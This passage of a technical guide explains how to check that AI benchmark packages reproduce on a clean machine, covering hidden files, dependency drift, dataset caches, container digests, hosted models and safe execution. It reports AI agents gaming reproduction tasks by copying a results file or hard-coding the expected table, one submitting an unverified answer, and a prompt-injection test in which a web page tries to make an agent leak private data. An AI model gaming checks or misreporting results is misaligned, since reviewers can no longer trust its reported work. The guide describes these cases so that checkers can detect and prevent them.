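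The saved answers make the result misleading when someone changes the prompt between the two runs. Suppose 30 of the first 150 answers were harmful, and the authors then improve the prompt template and restart the script. The script keeps the old answers and queries the model for the remaining 50, of which four are harmful. It reports 34 out of 200, or 17%, although no single template produced that figure. A fresh clone has no saved answers, so the script sends all 200 requests with the new template. If 8% of the answers are harmful, as in the batch of 50, it reports 16 out of 200. Both the restarted run and the fresh-clone run finish without an error.

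Leftover files can also hide a missing step. If a scoring script needs a file that the authors created with a program they have since deleted, the script runs on their machine but stops with an error for everyone else.

Samuel and colleagues removed old containers and images before each experiment, because remnants of failed builds could mask a fault. Benchmark authors can similarly start the final run in an empty output folder so that it doesn't reuse old answers. To let a run resume, the script can store the prompt and settings with each answer and reuse the answer only if they still match. Download caches need similar care, but authors also have to decide which version of the data the package should use.

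### Credentials and accepted licences

A research group's machine often has stored access keys that nobody thinks about any more. Some websites release a dataset only to logged-in users who have accepted its licence. Accepting it takes a minute, and the authors may have done so a year before they wrote the instructions.

Missing credentials usually cause a visible error, because the website refuses the download. Samuel and colleagues found that some notebooks needed credentials for cloud storage, which an automated check can't recreate. If the code skips the items it can't download or uses a public sample instead, no error appears, and the score comes from a smaller or easier test.

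The instructions should list every account, key and licence a user needs, and the code should stop if it can't get the full dataset. The checker should use a new account, since an old one may already have the necessary permissions. A key's other permissions also matter. In ScienceIDE, one model's key gave access to other models. After Geng and colleagues restricted the key and reran the affected tasks, the model's score on that sample fell from 0.365 to 0.294.

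### Steps missing from the instructions

Authors set up their machine and write the instructions later, often from memory, so they may leave out a tool they installed, a folder they renamed or an option they always type. Of the 60 packages that Muttakin and colleagues could not run in full, 42 had inadequate documentation, and about 19 of those left out key steps.

Error messages can be misleading. In one package, the command for starting a container lacked the option that gives the container access to the graphics processors. The program reported a division by zero, and the testers needed five hours to find the cause. Even a second tester with more than 15 years in software development, who retried 37 packages that the first had failed to run, got only one to run in part, by finding a missing parameter.

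A tester's machine can also hide a missing step. Muttakin and colleagues asked four outsiders to check their records for 20 of the packages, and the only disagreement arose because one evaluator already had build tools that the clean container lacked. If this evaluator had been the only tester, nobody would have noticed that the tools were necessary.

Manual changes to the results are more dangerous, because the program still runs without them. Someone may delete duplicate answers in a spreadsheet, or correct labels by hand as the invented package's authors did. The best remedy is to put every step, including the setup, into a script and run it from an empty container. If a step needs human judgement, the authors should publish the instructions they followed and the decisions they made.

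### Sources, symptoms and remedies

| Source of hidden state | Symptom in a clean run | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Untracked, ignored or unpushed file | Missing-file error, or a different score if the code has a fallback | List ignored files, commit what the run needs, and clone from the public address |
| Absolute path | Missing-file error, but no symptom if the old folder is still there | Test on another machine and make the location an option |
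| Reliance on the current directory | Missing-file error, or default settings without a warning | Work out paths from the script's own position |
| Environment variable or .env file | Error if a key is missing, but usually a different score if a setting is | Keep only secrets in .env and publish all other settings |
| Script that changes a declared setting | Completed run under different conditions | Test the running container and save the settings in effect |
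| Editable installation | No symptom in a clone, but a missing file or wrong score from the wheel | Install the wheel and run it outside the project folder |
| Notebook or session state | Undefined variable, or different output | Restart, run from top to bottom, and save that version |
| Leftover outputs | Different score, or a missing intermediate file | Start the final run with an empty output folder |
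| Credential or accepted licence | Refused download, or a smaller dataset if the code skips items | List the requirements and test with a new account |
| Undocumented manual step | Misleading error, or a score without the manual changes | Script every step and publish any human decisions |

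## Software, caches and outside data that change after release

A package can pass a fresh-clone check on release day and fail it a year later, even if nobody has touched the repository. Most repositories refer by name to outside resources such as libraries, datasets, container images and hosted models. Other people control what each name refers to and can change it at any time. The authors' machine kept what it first downloaded, so the package may keep working there long after it has stopped working for everyone else.

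### Declared, working and runtime dependencies

Even a small program can use a lot of outside software. Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, distinguish three layers of it:

- Declared dependencies are the libraries that the package lists.
- Working dependencies are the declared ones plus any that the code needs but the list omits.
- Runtime dependencies are the working ones plus every library that they bring in.

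Two formulas measure the distance between the layers, with bars standing for the number of libraries:

completeness gap = |working| − |declared|

runtime multiplier = |runtime| / |declared|

One machine-learning project in the study declared three libraries: scikit-learn, pandas and matplotlib. Its code also used NumPy, which it did not declare, so its completeness gap was 1. It loaded 52 packages when it ran, about 17 times the number declared, a ratio the study calls the runtime multiplier.

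Vangala and colleagues gave the same 100 programming tasks to three AI coding agents, which produced 300 projects. The prompt asked for complete code, instructions, and every dependency with its version. The researchers ran each project on a cloud machine, reset to the same 91 packages before every test, and counted the project as a success only if it ran without changes. Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) succeeded. The success rate was 89.2% for Python, 61.9% for JavaScript and 44.0% for Java.

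Missing dependencies caused only 10 of the 95 failures. Fifty projects had bugs in the code itself, such as wrong file locations, and 16 were too malformed to process. The counts for each agent show 13 projects with a missing dependency. However, Vangala and colleagues also give the figure as 13%, which would be 39 projects.

A typical Python project declared about 3 packages and loaded 37. These figures are rough, because the paper gives the average ratio of loaded to declared packages in Python as 12.3 in one place and 2.5 in another. Newer versions have since replaced all three agents (Claude Code with Opus 4.1, Codex 0.52.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), so the success rates are out of date, but libraries still load other libraries no matter who writes the code.

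Nobody went back to the projects a year later, so the study doesn't measure drift, but its package counts give an idea of how much could drift. Suppose each package has a 1% chance per year of changing in a way that breaks the program, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such change within a year is then about 3% with 3 packages and about 31% with 37.

An undeclared library can also disappear when the package that installs it changes. The machine-learning project could run without declaring NumPy because pandas installs it. In December 2025, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, reduced the size of its widely used evaluation library, lm-eval. According to *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), the basic installation no longer includes transformers and torch, which many programs use to run models locally. A benchmark that used torch but declared only lm-eval would have stopped working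 after that change.

### Lists, pins and lockfiles

The invented package lists its Python libraries without versions, so the versions a user gets depend on when they install it. The OpenAI library's change in November 2023 broke packages this way.

A new version can also change the score without causing an error. EleutherAI's *Recent Releases of lm-eval* lists several such changes in 2025. Version 0.4.9 set the default temperature to 0 for two of the programs that run models, raised the length limit for answers in one knowledge test, and switched another test to a different copy of its dataset. Version 0.4.9.1 removed a repeated "Let's think step by step" from the prompts of a reasoning test. Someone who installs lm-eval without naming a version therefore gets different tests depending on when they install it, though the changes may all be improvements. The release notes don't give the effect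 on scores.

Pinning the libraries on the list fixes part of the problem. If a project pins its 3 declared packages, the other 34 can still change. Version 0.4.9 of lm-eval also had to adapt a reasoning test to NumPy 2, and a benchmark that never mentions NumPy can break in the same way when another library brings in the new version.

A lockfile also covers the other 34, because the tool that generates it chooses a compatible set of versions once and records them all.

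| What the release contains | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unpinned list | The names of the declared libraries | All versions |
| List with pinned versions | The versions of the libraries on the list | Libraries that those bring in, and files replaced under the same version number |
| Lockfile with hashes | The exact files for every library, direct or indirect | System libraries, drivers, hardware, outside services, and whether the files remain available |

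The authors should create the lockfile before the final run, install from it, and compute the score in that environment. A lockfile made afterwards may list versions that the reported run did not use.

People can install a package without using the lockfile in its repository. Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) gives two installation commands. Inside a copy of the repository, `uv sync` installs from the project's lockfile. `pip install inspect-evals` uses the package's own list of 15 dependencies, of which 12 have only a minimum version, two have no version constraint and one is pinned to an exact version. Two people who both report using version 0.30.0 could therefore have different versions of the 14 libraries that aren't pinned.

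Loose version requirements make it easier to install packages together. Version 0.4.9.1 of lm-eval requires a version of `datasets` below 4.0.0, while inspect-evals 0.30.0 requires at least 4.8.5, so nobody can install both in one environment. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* describes the same problem within a single package of more than 120 evaluations, where pinning versions led to conflicts. Since 8 May 2026, new evaluations have stayed in their authors' own repositories, and users install each one separately. The register lists a full commit identifier for each, but none of the automated checks in the register's user guide covers lockfiles, so a registered evaluation can still change when its dependencies do.

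Some software lies outside a Python lockfile. According to Hugging Face's release notes, version 4.0.0 of its `datasets` library needs FFmpeg, a separate audio and video program, to decode recordings. A clean machine without FFmpeg can therefore be unable to open an audio test even when the lockfile pins the version of `datasets`. The version of Python matters too. One evaluation in inspect-evals doesn't run on Python 3.13 or 3.14, because a library it needs is installed only on 3.12 and below.

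Graphics drivers and hardware matter mostly when the benchmark runs a model locally. Different graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. If two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model produces, and the rest of the answer may then change too. A release can't include the hardware, but the authors can state which processor they used.

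### Datasets and their caches

Hugging Face also runs the Hub, a website that hosts many public datasets and models. Suppose the invented package downloads its 200 requests from there and doesn't specify a version. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes how files are stored and found, and a download goes roughly like this:

1. The code asks for the dataset by name. With no version given, the library uses the branch "main".
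2. The library finds the latest commit on "main" and saves its identifier in a folder called `refs`.
3. It checks whether the folder `snapshots` already has the requested file for that commit.
4. If so, it opens the local copy. If not, it downloads the file and adds it to the cache.

If the maintainers have changed the dataset, step 2 finds a new commit and step 4 downloads the new file. The old file stays on disk, as Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* explains. A machine without a connection can skip the online lookup and use the old identifier saved in `refs`.

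Programs built on the Hub may have their own caching rules. Inspect's function for loading Hub datasets uses a previously cached version by default, according to the UK AI Security Institute's changelog. Authors who use it may therefore be testing on old data even with a good internet connection.

Suppose the invented package's developers downloaded the dataset in January, and in March the dataset's maintainers replaced 20 requests that were hard to score. Ten of the 24 harmful answers were to the original 20 requests, and the model gives harmful answers to only two of the replacements. Ignoring the other local files, a fresh clone now gets 24 − 10 + 2 = 16 harmful answers, or 8%, while the developers still get 12%. If the maintainers had deleted the dataset instead, the fresh clone would stop with an error and the developers would notice nothing.

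Specifying the dataset's revision prevents the March change from affecting the score, because every machine then loads the January data, as long as the Hub still has it. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* asks developers to specify a commit identifier when they load a dataset from the Hub, and to link to GitHub files by commit identifier instead of branch name.

A checksum, which is a published hash of the data, lets code check the file itself. It is most useful for downloads from ordinary websites, where the address stays the same if someone replaces the file. It can also catch a changed file in the cache. As Hugging Face describes it, the library finds a cached file by its location, without recomputing the hash. If an author corrected a typo in the cached file by hand, the run would use the edited data under the original commit's identifier. Code that compared the file's hash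 with the checksum before each run would find the mismatch and stop.

Neither measure keeps the data online. In February 2026, the Inspect Evals version of MLE-Bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions, began skipping a competition about detecting whale calls because it was no longer available. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains how to install an earlier version of the library from an old commit. That brings back the code for the whale competition but not its data, so only someone with a saved copy could still run it. Where the licence allows, the authors should put a copy of the data in a long-term archive, and the checksum will let others confirm that the data is the same.

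#### When the data is unchanged but won't load

A dataset can also become unusable when the library that reads it changes. Many datasets on the Hub used to come with a loading script, a small Python program that `datasets` ran to read the files. Version 4.0.0 of the library ended support for these scripts.

GAIA, a test of general AI assistants, was one of the affected datasets. In *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, NelsonGc reported on the Hub that the new version of the library failed to load it. One of the dataset's maintainers replied that they had no time to fix it and invited others to do so. Another user then submitted a version in Parquet, a standard table format that needs no script. In the meantime, anyone who still had the older library could load the original.

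EleutherAI had the same problem with many tests at once. The release notes for *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2025) describe a temporary pin to versions of `datasets` below 4.0.0. EleutherAI had already switched some tests to Parquet copies. The pin keeps the original data and the way it is read, but causes the conflict with inspect-evals. A converted dataset works with current software, but someone has to check that the conversion kept every item and its order.

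The GAIA case also shows why authors should pin the data and the software together. A package that pinned the old dataset commit but not the version of `datasets` would fail under 4.0.0. It would keep failing after the maintainers accepted the Parquet version, because it would still request the commit with the script. A package with no pins would start working again, possibly with different items. A package with both pins would load the original data throughout.

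### Image tags and digests

A container image can pin the system libraries that a lockfile leaves out, provided everyone uses the same image. People usually refer to an image by a tag, such as `python:3.11`. A tag is a label in an online registry, and the publisher can move it to a new image. Publishers of common base images do this regularly to include security updates, so the same tag may give different system libraries in March and in June.

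A digest is a hash of the image's manifest, a file that lists the hashes of the image's contents. As with a Git commit, changing the contents changes the hash, so a digest always refers to the same image, even if the tag is later reassigned to a different one.

Docker normally uses a local copy of a tagged image if it has one, so the authors may be running the March image in June without knowing it. A newcomer has no local copy and gets the June image. Referring to the image by its digest ensures that both run the same one.

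Many packages include a Dockerfile, the recipe for building an image, but not the image itself. Specifying the base image by digest doesn't fix the versions of the software that the recipe adds to it. If a line in the Dockerfile installs the newest version of a library, two people who build the image three months apart can get different versions. It is safer to publish the built image and its digest, along with the Dockerfile to show how the image was made. The publisher can still delete the image, so it needs an archived copy as much as the data does.

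Containers also share the host's kernel and use its graphics driver, and the program that runs them can change. The changelog for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect includes a correction to how Inspect handles files under Docker Engine 28, a problem that no container image would have fixed.

A fixed image also preserves its faults. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, found such a fault in OSWorld, the benchmark that preceded OSWorld 2.0. One task involved the computer's battery percentage, but the released virtual machine (a simulated computer) had no battery information. Every agent that used this image would fail the task, and rerunning it would give the same result.

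### Hosted models

Authors can pin a library or dataset because they can download its files and compute a hash. They can't do this with a hosted model, because they only send the provider a model name and a prompt and get back an answer. The provider can change the model behind the name, the software that runs it, or the filters that block certain requests and answers.

A dated model name, such as the example `claude-opus-4-1-20250805` in Inspect Evals' instructions, is better than a general name because it identifies a particular version, whereas a general name could refer to several. But the authors still depend on the provider to keep that version unchanged and available. When the provider withdraws it, as happened with the models in five of the papers that Angermeir and colleagues examined, the run stops with an error. If the package uses a general name that now leads to a newer model,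 the run finishes, but the score belongs to a different model.

Even researchers who study benchmark reliability can lose this information. Dong and colleagues used two AI models to judge 150 recorded agent runs, and their files contain the name Claude Sonnet but not the exact revision. The damage is limited because two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including every one on which the models disagreed. The final labels for the other 46 rest on the two models' agreement, and nobody can be sure of querying the same Claude model again.

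A lockfile can make matters worse when someone tests a newer model. The changelog for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect lists fixes for two faults: Claude models that Inspect didn't recognise returned an error when an agent's tools changed partway through a run, and long answers from Gemini models ended too early. A lockfile from before these fixes would keep both faults. The truncated answers are the greater worry for a safety benchmark, because a scorer might label an answer harmless if the harmful part was cut off.

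The original lockfile is therefore the right one for reproducing the old score, but it may not suit tests of a new model. A tester who updates the software should publish the new lockfile and, if the old model is still available, run that model with both the old and new software to see whether the update alone changes the score.

Benchmark authors can't prevent a hosted model from changing, so they should save every answer with the full model name, the date and the settings. Others can then still rerun the scoring. Authors can also report a score for a model whose files anyone can download, and pin those files by commit and hash. If a later checker reproduces that score but not the hosted model's, the cause is more likely a change in the hosted service than a fault in the package.

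### Tasks on live websites

Some agent benchmarks use real websites, so they depend on even more outside services. A shop may redesign its pages, a restaurant may close, or a search engine may start blocking automated visitors. The agent can then fail for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and the reference answer may no longer be correct.

Dong and colleagues looked for such cases in 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They found that broken tasks caused 7 of them (4.7%). Two were in OSWorld, and five were among the 23 failures from AssistantBench, which asks agents to find answers on the open web. In those five, the agents ran into search engines that no longer worked or into CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors. In one run, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google.

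Five out of 23 recorded failures is 22%, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 42%. Because it covers only failures, this figure doesn't measure the share of AssistantBench tasks that are broken. The researchers didn't examine successful runs, so they can't say how often a change to a website made a task easier. A CAPTCHA also doesn't always mean that a website has changed, since the site may show one to a university's server and not to a home computer on the same day.

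A blocked website lowers an agent's score in AssistantBench, but it could raise the score in a safety benchmark. Suppose a test places hidden instructions on a web page to see whether an agent will follow them and send someone's private data to a stranger. If the page has disappeared, the agent never sees the instructions, and the scorer records no leak. The benchmark should confirm that the agent received the page before counting the run as safe.

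Benchmark authors can avoid most of this drift by running their own copies of the websites, but this makes the test somewhat less realistic and doesn't work when the test is about finding current information. For tests that need the live web, Dong and colleagues recommend dating the tasks and reference answers, logging the sources the agent retrieved, and releasing screenshots. When they removed the screenshots from the records, their two AI judges changed their verdicts on 12 and 13 of the 150 runs. An error message or a CAPTCHA may be visible only in a screenshot, and the website may have changed again by the time someone checks the result.

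## Running a fresh-clone check step by step

In a fresh-clone check, the checker starts with a claim about the package, follows only the release's instructions, and ends with a folder of evidence that someone else can inspect. For a Python package on a Linux machine with Docker, the container program, the check takes about twenty short commands. Words in capitals stand for values the checker fills in.

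### State the claim

"The package works" is too vague to test. Before running anything, the checker writes down the commit, the command, the expected result and a time limit. The invented package makes two claims:

- The scoring command finds 24 harmful answers among the 200 saved ones.
- Querying the named model again and scoring its new answers gives about 24 harmful answers out of 200.

Checking the saved answers takes only a replay, while checking new ones takes a rerun, so the package can pass one test and fail the other. The checker should also decide how far a score may be from the reported one before seeing the result, since they may otherwise be tempted to choose a limit that the score meets.

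If the paper doesn't name a commit, the checker uses the latest one, records its identifier and lists the omission as a fault of the release.

### Start a clean environment and clone into it

```
docker run -it --name check1 IMAGE@sha256:DIGEST bash
```

This command starts a container from one exact image and opens a shell in it. The container has its own home directory, without the user's settings or caches, and Docker doesn't copy the user's environment variables into it unless configured to.

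Docker's standard Python image includes compilers, so a checker who uses it won't notice if the instructions omit one that the package needs. If the README (the page of instructions in the repository) specifies only Ubuntu, the check should start from a plain Ubuntu image.

Without Docker, a checker can get part of the way with one line:

```
env -i HOME="$(mktemp -d)" PATH=/usr/bin:/bin bash --noprofile --norc
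```

This opens a shell with an empty temporary home directory and no inherited environment variables. Removing the variables matters because one like `HF_HOME` can still point Hugging Face's library to a cache elsewhere on the disk. The rest of the disk stays visible, so an absolute path to the author's old folder would still work.

The checker then clones the repository inside the clean environment:

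```
git clone PUBLIC-ADDRESS bench
cd bench
git checkout --detach COMMIT
git rev-parse HEAD
git status --short --ignored
```

The address has to be the public one, so that `checkout` fails if the author never pushed the commit. The new environment has no saved Git login, so the clone fails if the repository is still private. `rev-parse` prints the full commit identifier for the record. The last command should print nothing, because any file it lists is not part of the commit.

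Some packages fail at the cloning step. The first version of Zhao and Lin's package did, because it lacked a commit that its other commits depended on.

### Install and run only what the release says

```
mkdir /check
script -a /check/session.log
python -m pip install -r requirements.txt
python -m pip freeze > /check/installed.txt
```

`script` records everything that appears in the terminal until the checker types `exit`. The checker uses the install command in the README, even if the repository has a lockfile that the README doesn't use, because that is what a new user would do. `pip freeze` lists the version of every Python library that the installation brought in.

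The checker then copies each command from the README and pastes it unchanged, including any typos. A command that fails because of a misspelled file name is a finding. If the README uses "path to your data" without explaining which data, the checker has to guess and logs the guess. People who know the field fill such gaps without noticing. They create a missing folder or move to the right directory, and afterwards they remember the instructions as complete.

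After an ordinary replay, it is worth repeating it without a network connection. This command, typed outside the container, disconnects it:

```
docker network disconnect bridge check1
```

A scoring script that depends on an undeclared download will then stop with an error, unless it has a fallback. This test isn't in the README's instructions, so the checker should report its result separately.

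### Record problems, stop on time and save the evidence

For every problem, the checker needs to log the command, the full error message and what they did next. Anything they did that isn't in the README counts as a departure, however trivial it seemed.

The log should also separate a crash from a bad result. *DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) packages 60 old bugs from distributed systems (software that runs as several cooperating processes) for AI coding agents to fix. Each bug comes with a script that should report "FAIL" on the unrepaired code. A script that crashes also returns an error code, so when an AI agent checks a new package, it counts the bug as confirmed only if "FAIL" appears in the output. It has separate categories for a failed setup, a script error, an unexpected pass and a timeout. A benchmark check can use nearly the same categories, with "different score" as one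 of them.

The right time limit depends on the package. Yan and colleagues allow 30 minutes for setup and 5 for the script. Chu and colleagues allow four hours for setup and debugging, because language models need a lot of computation and hosted ones respond unpredictably. A benchmark can need two days on a graphics processor without being faulty, so the checker's working time should have a limit separate from the run time. `timeout 4h COMMAND` stops a command after four hours. A timeout doesn't prove the package is broken, so the report should call it a timeout, not a failure.

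Before closing the container, the checker saves what changed:

```
git diff > /check/changes.patch
git status --short --ignored > /check/files.txt
sha256sum DATA-FILES RESULT-FILES > /check/hashes.txt
```

Two more commands, typed outside the container, list every file that changed inside it and copy out the evidence:

```
docker diff check1 > changed-files.txt
docker cp check1:/check ./evidence
```

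Yan and colleagues' agent includes the last 20 lines of output in its report. That is enough for a summary, but the checker should also keep the full log, because the error that caused the problem may be hundreds of lines earlier.

### Five levels of isolation

A container is one of several ways to isolate the check from the author's setup. Each level in this table includes the ones above it.

| Level | Hidden local state it newly exposes | What it can still hide | Cost |
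|---|---|---|---|
| New directory | Untracked, ignored and unpushed files, leftover outputs | Installed libraries, caches, environment variables, absolute paths | A few minutes |
| New virtual environment (a separate set of Python libraries) | Undeclared or locally edited Python libraries | Caches, environment variables, system programs, absolute paths | Minutes, plus download time |
| New container | Environment variables, personal settings, caches, absolute paths, missing system programs | Dependence on the graphics driver, hardware or local network | Perhaps an hour the first time, less afterwards |
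| New machine | Dependence on a particular driver, processor or network | The author's knowledge, accounts and accepted licences | Hours, and sometimes rented hardware |
| New person | Unwritten steps, unexplained terms, access that only the authors have | Knowledge that everyone in the field shares | Hours or days of someone's time |

Virtual environments are popular because they are quick, but Bhatnagar and Marla (2026) point out in *Arya Forge* that a new one still shares the host machine and its package cache. pip also keeps libraries that it has compiled, so a new virtual environment can reuse one that was compiled on the author's machine last year, and the author won't learn that the installation needs a compiler.

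Moving to a new container catches many more faults. *BenchMeUp* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents build software-engineering benchmarks from written descriptions. The system reruns each agent's scripts in a fresh container. In 108 of 198 test items (55%), a stage that had worked in the agent's own container failed in the fresh one, most often because it relied on something the agent had installed or left behind. The rate may be higher or lower for human authors, but the cause is the same.

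A new container is probably the best choice for most authors. It exposes nearly everything on the machine that could affect the score, and the author can run it again after every repair. A benchmark that runs a model locally also needs a new machine, because the model's answers can depend on the graphics processor.

### Environments that only look clean

Making a new clone is safer and more thorough than cleaning the existing folder, which authors sometimes do instead. The usual cleaning command, `git clean -fd`, deletes untracked files and folders but leaves ignored ones. In the invented package, the correction file is in an ignored folder, so it remains and the replay still gives 24. Adding `x` deletes ignored files too, including the corrections. Neither command affects caches, installed libraries or settings outside the folder.

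Yan and colleagues deliberately use `git clean -fd` because compiling a whole system from scratch for each run would be very slow. They tested ten models twice on each of the 31 hardest bugs, 620 runs in total. Between runs, a reset command undoes the agent's edits and deletes new files that Git doesn't ignore, but it keeps the storage volume that holds the code and the compiled program. Git is normally configured to ignore compiled files, so these survive and the next run recompiles only what changed. However, an ignored file left by one agent could still be there for the next.

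Before accepting a bug into the benchmark, they use a stricter test. The whole procedure has to work in a fresh container, the setup has to work a second time when its results already exist, and everything has to work again after a `clean` command deletes the volume. `clean` still keeps a cached copy of the project's repository, which other bugs from the same project share. Only `clean-all` deletes that copy, so testing whether the original download still works would require a run after `clean-all`.

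Containers can also bring the author's files along. This command starts a new container but gives it the author's own folder:

```
docker run -it -v /home/maria/bench:/bench IMAGE bash
```

The correction file and the .env file are both inside the folder, so the check will pass for the same reason the package works on Maria's machine. Making the folder read-only doesn't help, because the package only needs to read those files. `docker inspect check1` lists any folders the container shares with the host. A similar problem arises when someone builds an image from a working folder and the Dockerfile contains the line `COPY . .`. Docker doesn't follow Git's ignore rules, so it copies ignored files into the image unless a .dockerignore file excludes them. The image should come from a fresh clone.

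DDBench deliberately passes the user's API keys to the coding agents it tests and gives them read access to the user's agent settings. The agents need a key to work, but personal instructions in a settings folder could change how they behave. A fresh-clone check should therefore supply the key and leave out the settings.

*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of memory in software agents, is stricter about its agents' working folder. Nobody may mount the benchmark's own repository, the hidden answers, the reference solutions or local credentials there. Its instructions also call for a new results folder and include a warning that the containers isolate files but not network access.

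### Running a stranger's code safely

Running a package gives its code the same access that the user has in that environment. Conferences that evaluate research code mainly check whether it works, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (Rani and Rossow, 2026) notes that passing such an evaluation does not guarantee that the code is secure.

Rani and Rossow ran automatic scanners on 1,388 packages from four leading security conferences and got 132,431 warnings. They examined 250 of these and found that 138 were false alarms, 102 pointed to unsafe practices that outsiders had no known way to exploit in normal use, and ten pointed to unsafe code that an outsider could plausibly reach. Those ten are 4% of the sample, but the sample took five warnings from each of the 50 most widespread types, so 4% is not the rate for all warnings, let alone for packages.

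In one case, a program cached a processed copy of each benchmark file next to the original, as a Python pickle file. Loading a pickle file can run code, and the program compared checksums only after loading it. Anyone could publish an ordinary-looking benchmark file with a malicious pickle file beside it and run their own code on other people's machines. Starting with an empty cache wouldn't protect the checker, because the malicious file arrives with the data.

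Another case involved GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated tasks. Many projects refer to other people's actions by a label that can be changed, not by a specific commit, so an action's owner can replace its code at any time. One package's automated task wrote software-signing keys to disk before running such an action. A checker who copies a repository to their own GitHub account should keep its automated tasks switched off, or at least give them no secrets.

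Sensible precautions take little time:

- Run the container in a disposable virtual machine, because containers share the host's kernel and are a weaker barrier.
- Don't mount a home folder or Docker's control socket, which would let the code control the host.
- Create a new API key that works only for the model in question, set a low spending limit, and cancel the key afterwards.
- Enter the key with `read -rs` so that it doesn't appear in the recorded session, and search the logs for it before sharing them.
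- Keep harmful prompts and answers out of public logs.

The spending limit is especially important if an AI agent runs the check unattended. Luo (2026), whose *XScientist* system records the work of AI research agents, warns that long-running agents can use up API credit unexpectedly. The checker also can't rely on the release to include a warning about harmful material, because Chu and colleagues found ethical guidance in only 6% of the safety benchmarks they examined.

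### Who should run the check

The author should run the check first, before anyone else sees the package, because they can quickly fix a missing file. But authors know what their instructions were supposed to say, so they may fill in missing steps without noticing, even in a clean container. Putting the README's commands into a script and running it, instead of typing the commands, helps prevent this.

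After that, an uninvolved colleague should try the check, ideally someone with the skills of an ordinary user. The author shouldn't sit next to them. Every question the colleague needs to ask is a gap in the instructions and belongs in the log.

A second tester sometimes gets a different result. Chu and colleagues' agreement statistics imply that, for 22 of 24 packages, their two testers agreed on whether the example ran, and for the other two they disagreed. Chu and colleagues kept the better outcome, which is reasonable for finding out whether an expert can use a package. In a fresh-clone check, though, one careful person's failure is evidence that the instructions aren't enough, so the report should give both outcomes.

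An AI agent can run the check cheaply. In a new session it has no memory of the project, and it can save every command and its output. In *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a paper, its code and its README in a fresh container. The agent ran a command, read the output and tried to fix any error, repeating this until the code ran or it had no more fixes to try. It set up 28% of the security research packages that human experts had run. For the rest, the system kept the container and a log of commands and errors so a human expert could continue from there.

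Baek and Pradel (2026), in *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation*, had more success with their agent, Artisan, which writes a script to reproduce a table of results. It succeeded for 44 of 60 tables from software-engineering papers, at an average of $0.45 and 48 minutes per table, and helped find 20 previously unknown errors in the papers or their packages. The researchers had already confirmed that a person could reproduce each of the 60 tables, and none needed a private API or special hardware.

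The agent also has to be new to the project. Zhao and Lin did not count a later check of their package as independent, because the agent that ran it had helped with the packaging.

The main drawback of agents is that they repair things without being asked. As they get better at fixing software, their success becomes weaker evidence that the instructions work. Heye and colleagues' agent was supposed to make repairs, since their aim was to get the code running. Artisan may also fix a broken package, such as one with an outdated Dockerfile. One of its scripts installs an older version of the NumPy library before running the authors' program. The script reproduces the table, but unless the original instructions include that step, a person who followed them might have got an error.

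### A first pass without edits, then logged repairs

The solution is to run the check twice. In the first pass, nobody repairs anything. Telling an agent not to edit files isn't enough, because it may still install a missing library or set a variable. It is more reliable to let the agent copy the README's commands into a file, compare that file with the README, and then run it without the agent:

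```
timeout 4h bash -ex steps.sh > /check/first-pass.log 2>&1
```

The options make the shell print each command and stop at the first error. This pass determines the result of the fresh-clone check. A failure goes in the report even if it takes only ten seconds to fix.

In the second pass, the checker or the agent may make repairs to find out what is wrong and whether more faults lie behind the first one. This pass needs a few rules:

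- Edit a copy and leave the released file alone. The agents in *PaperRepro* (2026), a system for checking social science papers, work this way so that others can trace every change.
- Log each repair separately. Luo's system records which problem led to the repair, which file changed, which checks ran again and whether the change created new risks.
- Turn the repairs into a script or patch that works without the agent, and test it in a fresh container.

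The log must also show that the reported number came from a completed run. In one of Luo's tests, two agents tried to reproduce a published result. The original script failed for both because an old version of xlrd, a library that reads Excel files, used a function that Python 3.13 no longer has. One agent submitted an answer anyway, without verifying it.

Agents may also take shortcuts when they know the expected result. While developing Artisan, Baek and Pradel saw an agent write a script that copied a results file from the package. Another agent stored the expected table in encoded form inside its script and decoded it at the end. In response, they replaced the numbers in the table with question marks, ran every script in a fresh container, and had a language model judge whether the script really computed the results. When some numbers are wrong, the agent learns which ones it got right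 but not what the others should be.

For the invented package, a checker can ask the agent for the number of harmful answers without mentioning 24. If the README or a results file contains the number, someone has to read the script and confirm that the scorer produced the number the agent reported.

### Testing the built package outside its source folder

If the authors also offer a wheel, these commands, typed in the fresh clone, build it and test it outside the source folder:

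```
python -m pip wheel --no-deps -w /tmp/dist .
python -m venv /tmp/new
cd /tmp
/tmp/new/bin/pip install /tmp/dist/*.whl
/tmp/new/bin/python -c "import bench; print(bench.__file__)"
```

The last line prints where Python loaded the code from. If that is the source folder, the test isn't using the wheel. In the invented package, running the installed scorer would then expose the missing patterns.json.

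Bhatnagar and Marla ran this kind of check on Arya Forge, a program that prepares and checks financial training data for language models. In their original workspace, 190 tests passed. They then unpacked only the source code and installed its dependencies in a new virtual environment, where 169 tests passed and 21 failed because they needed private data files. They listed those 21 tests and excluded them from the portable set instead of counting them as passes.

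For a later version, they built a wheel from a clean copy of the source archive and installed it in a fresh environment outside the source folder. All 182 of that version's tests passed, and none were skipped. Some of these tests check for packaging faults. One confirms that the installed program can find its settings file, and another confirms that the ignore rules for generated data don't also exclude source files that the evaluation needs.

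The 182 passes show that the code works when installed, at least on one Mac with Python 3.13, but not that the paper's results are reproducible. The 100,000 financial records behind those results are private, and the authors say that the code alone can't reconstruct everything they reported. They also don't count a new environment on the original machine as an independent replication.

### The invented package, round by round

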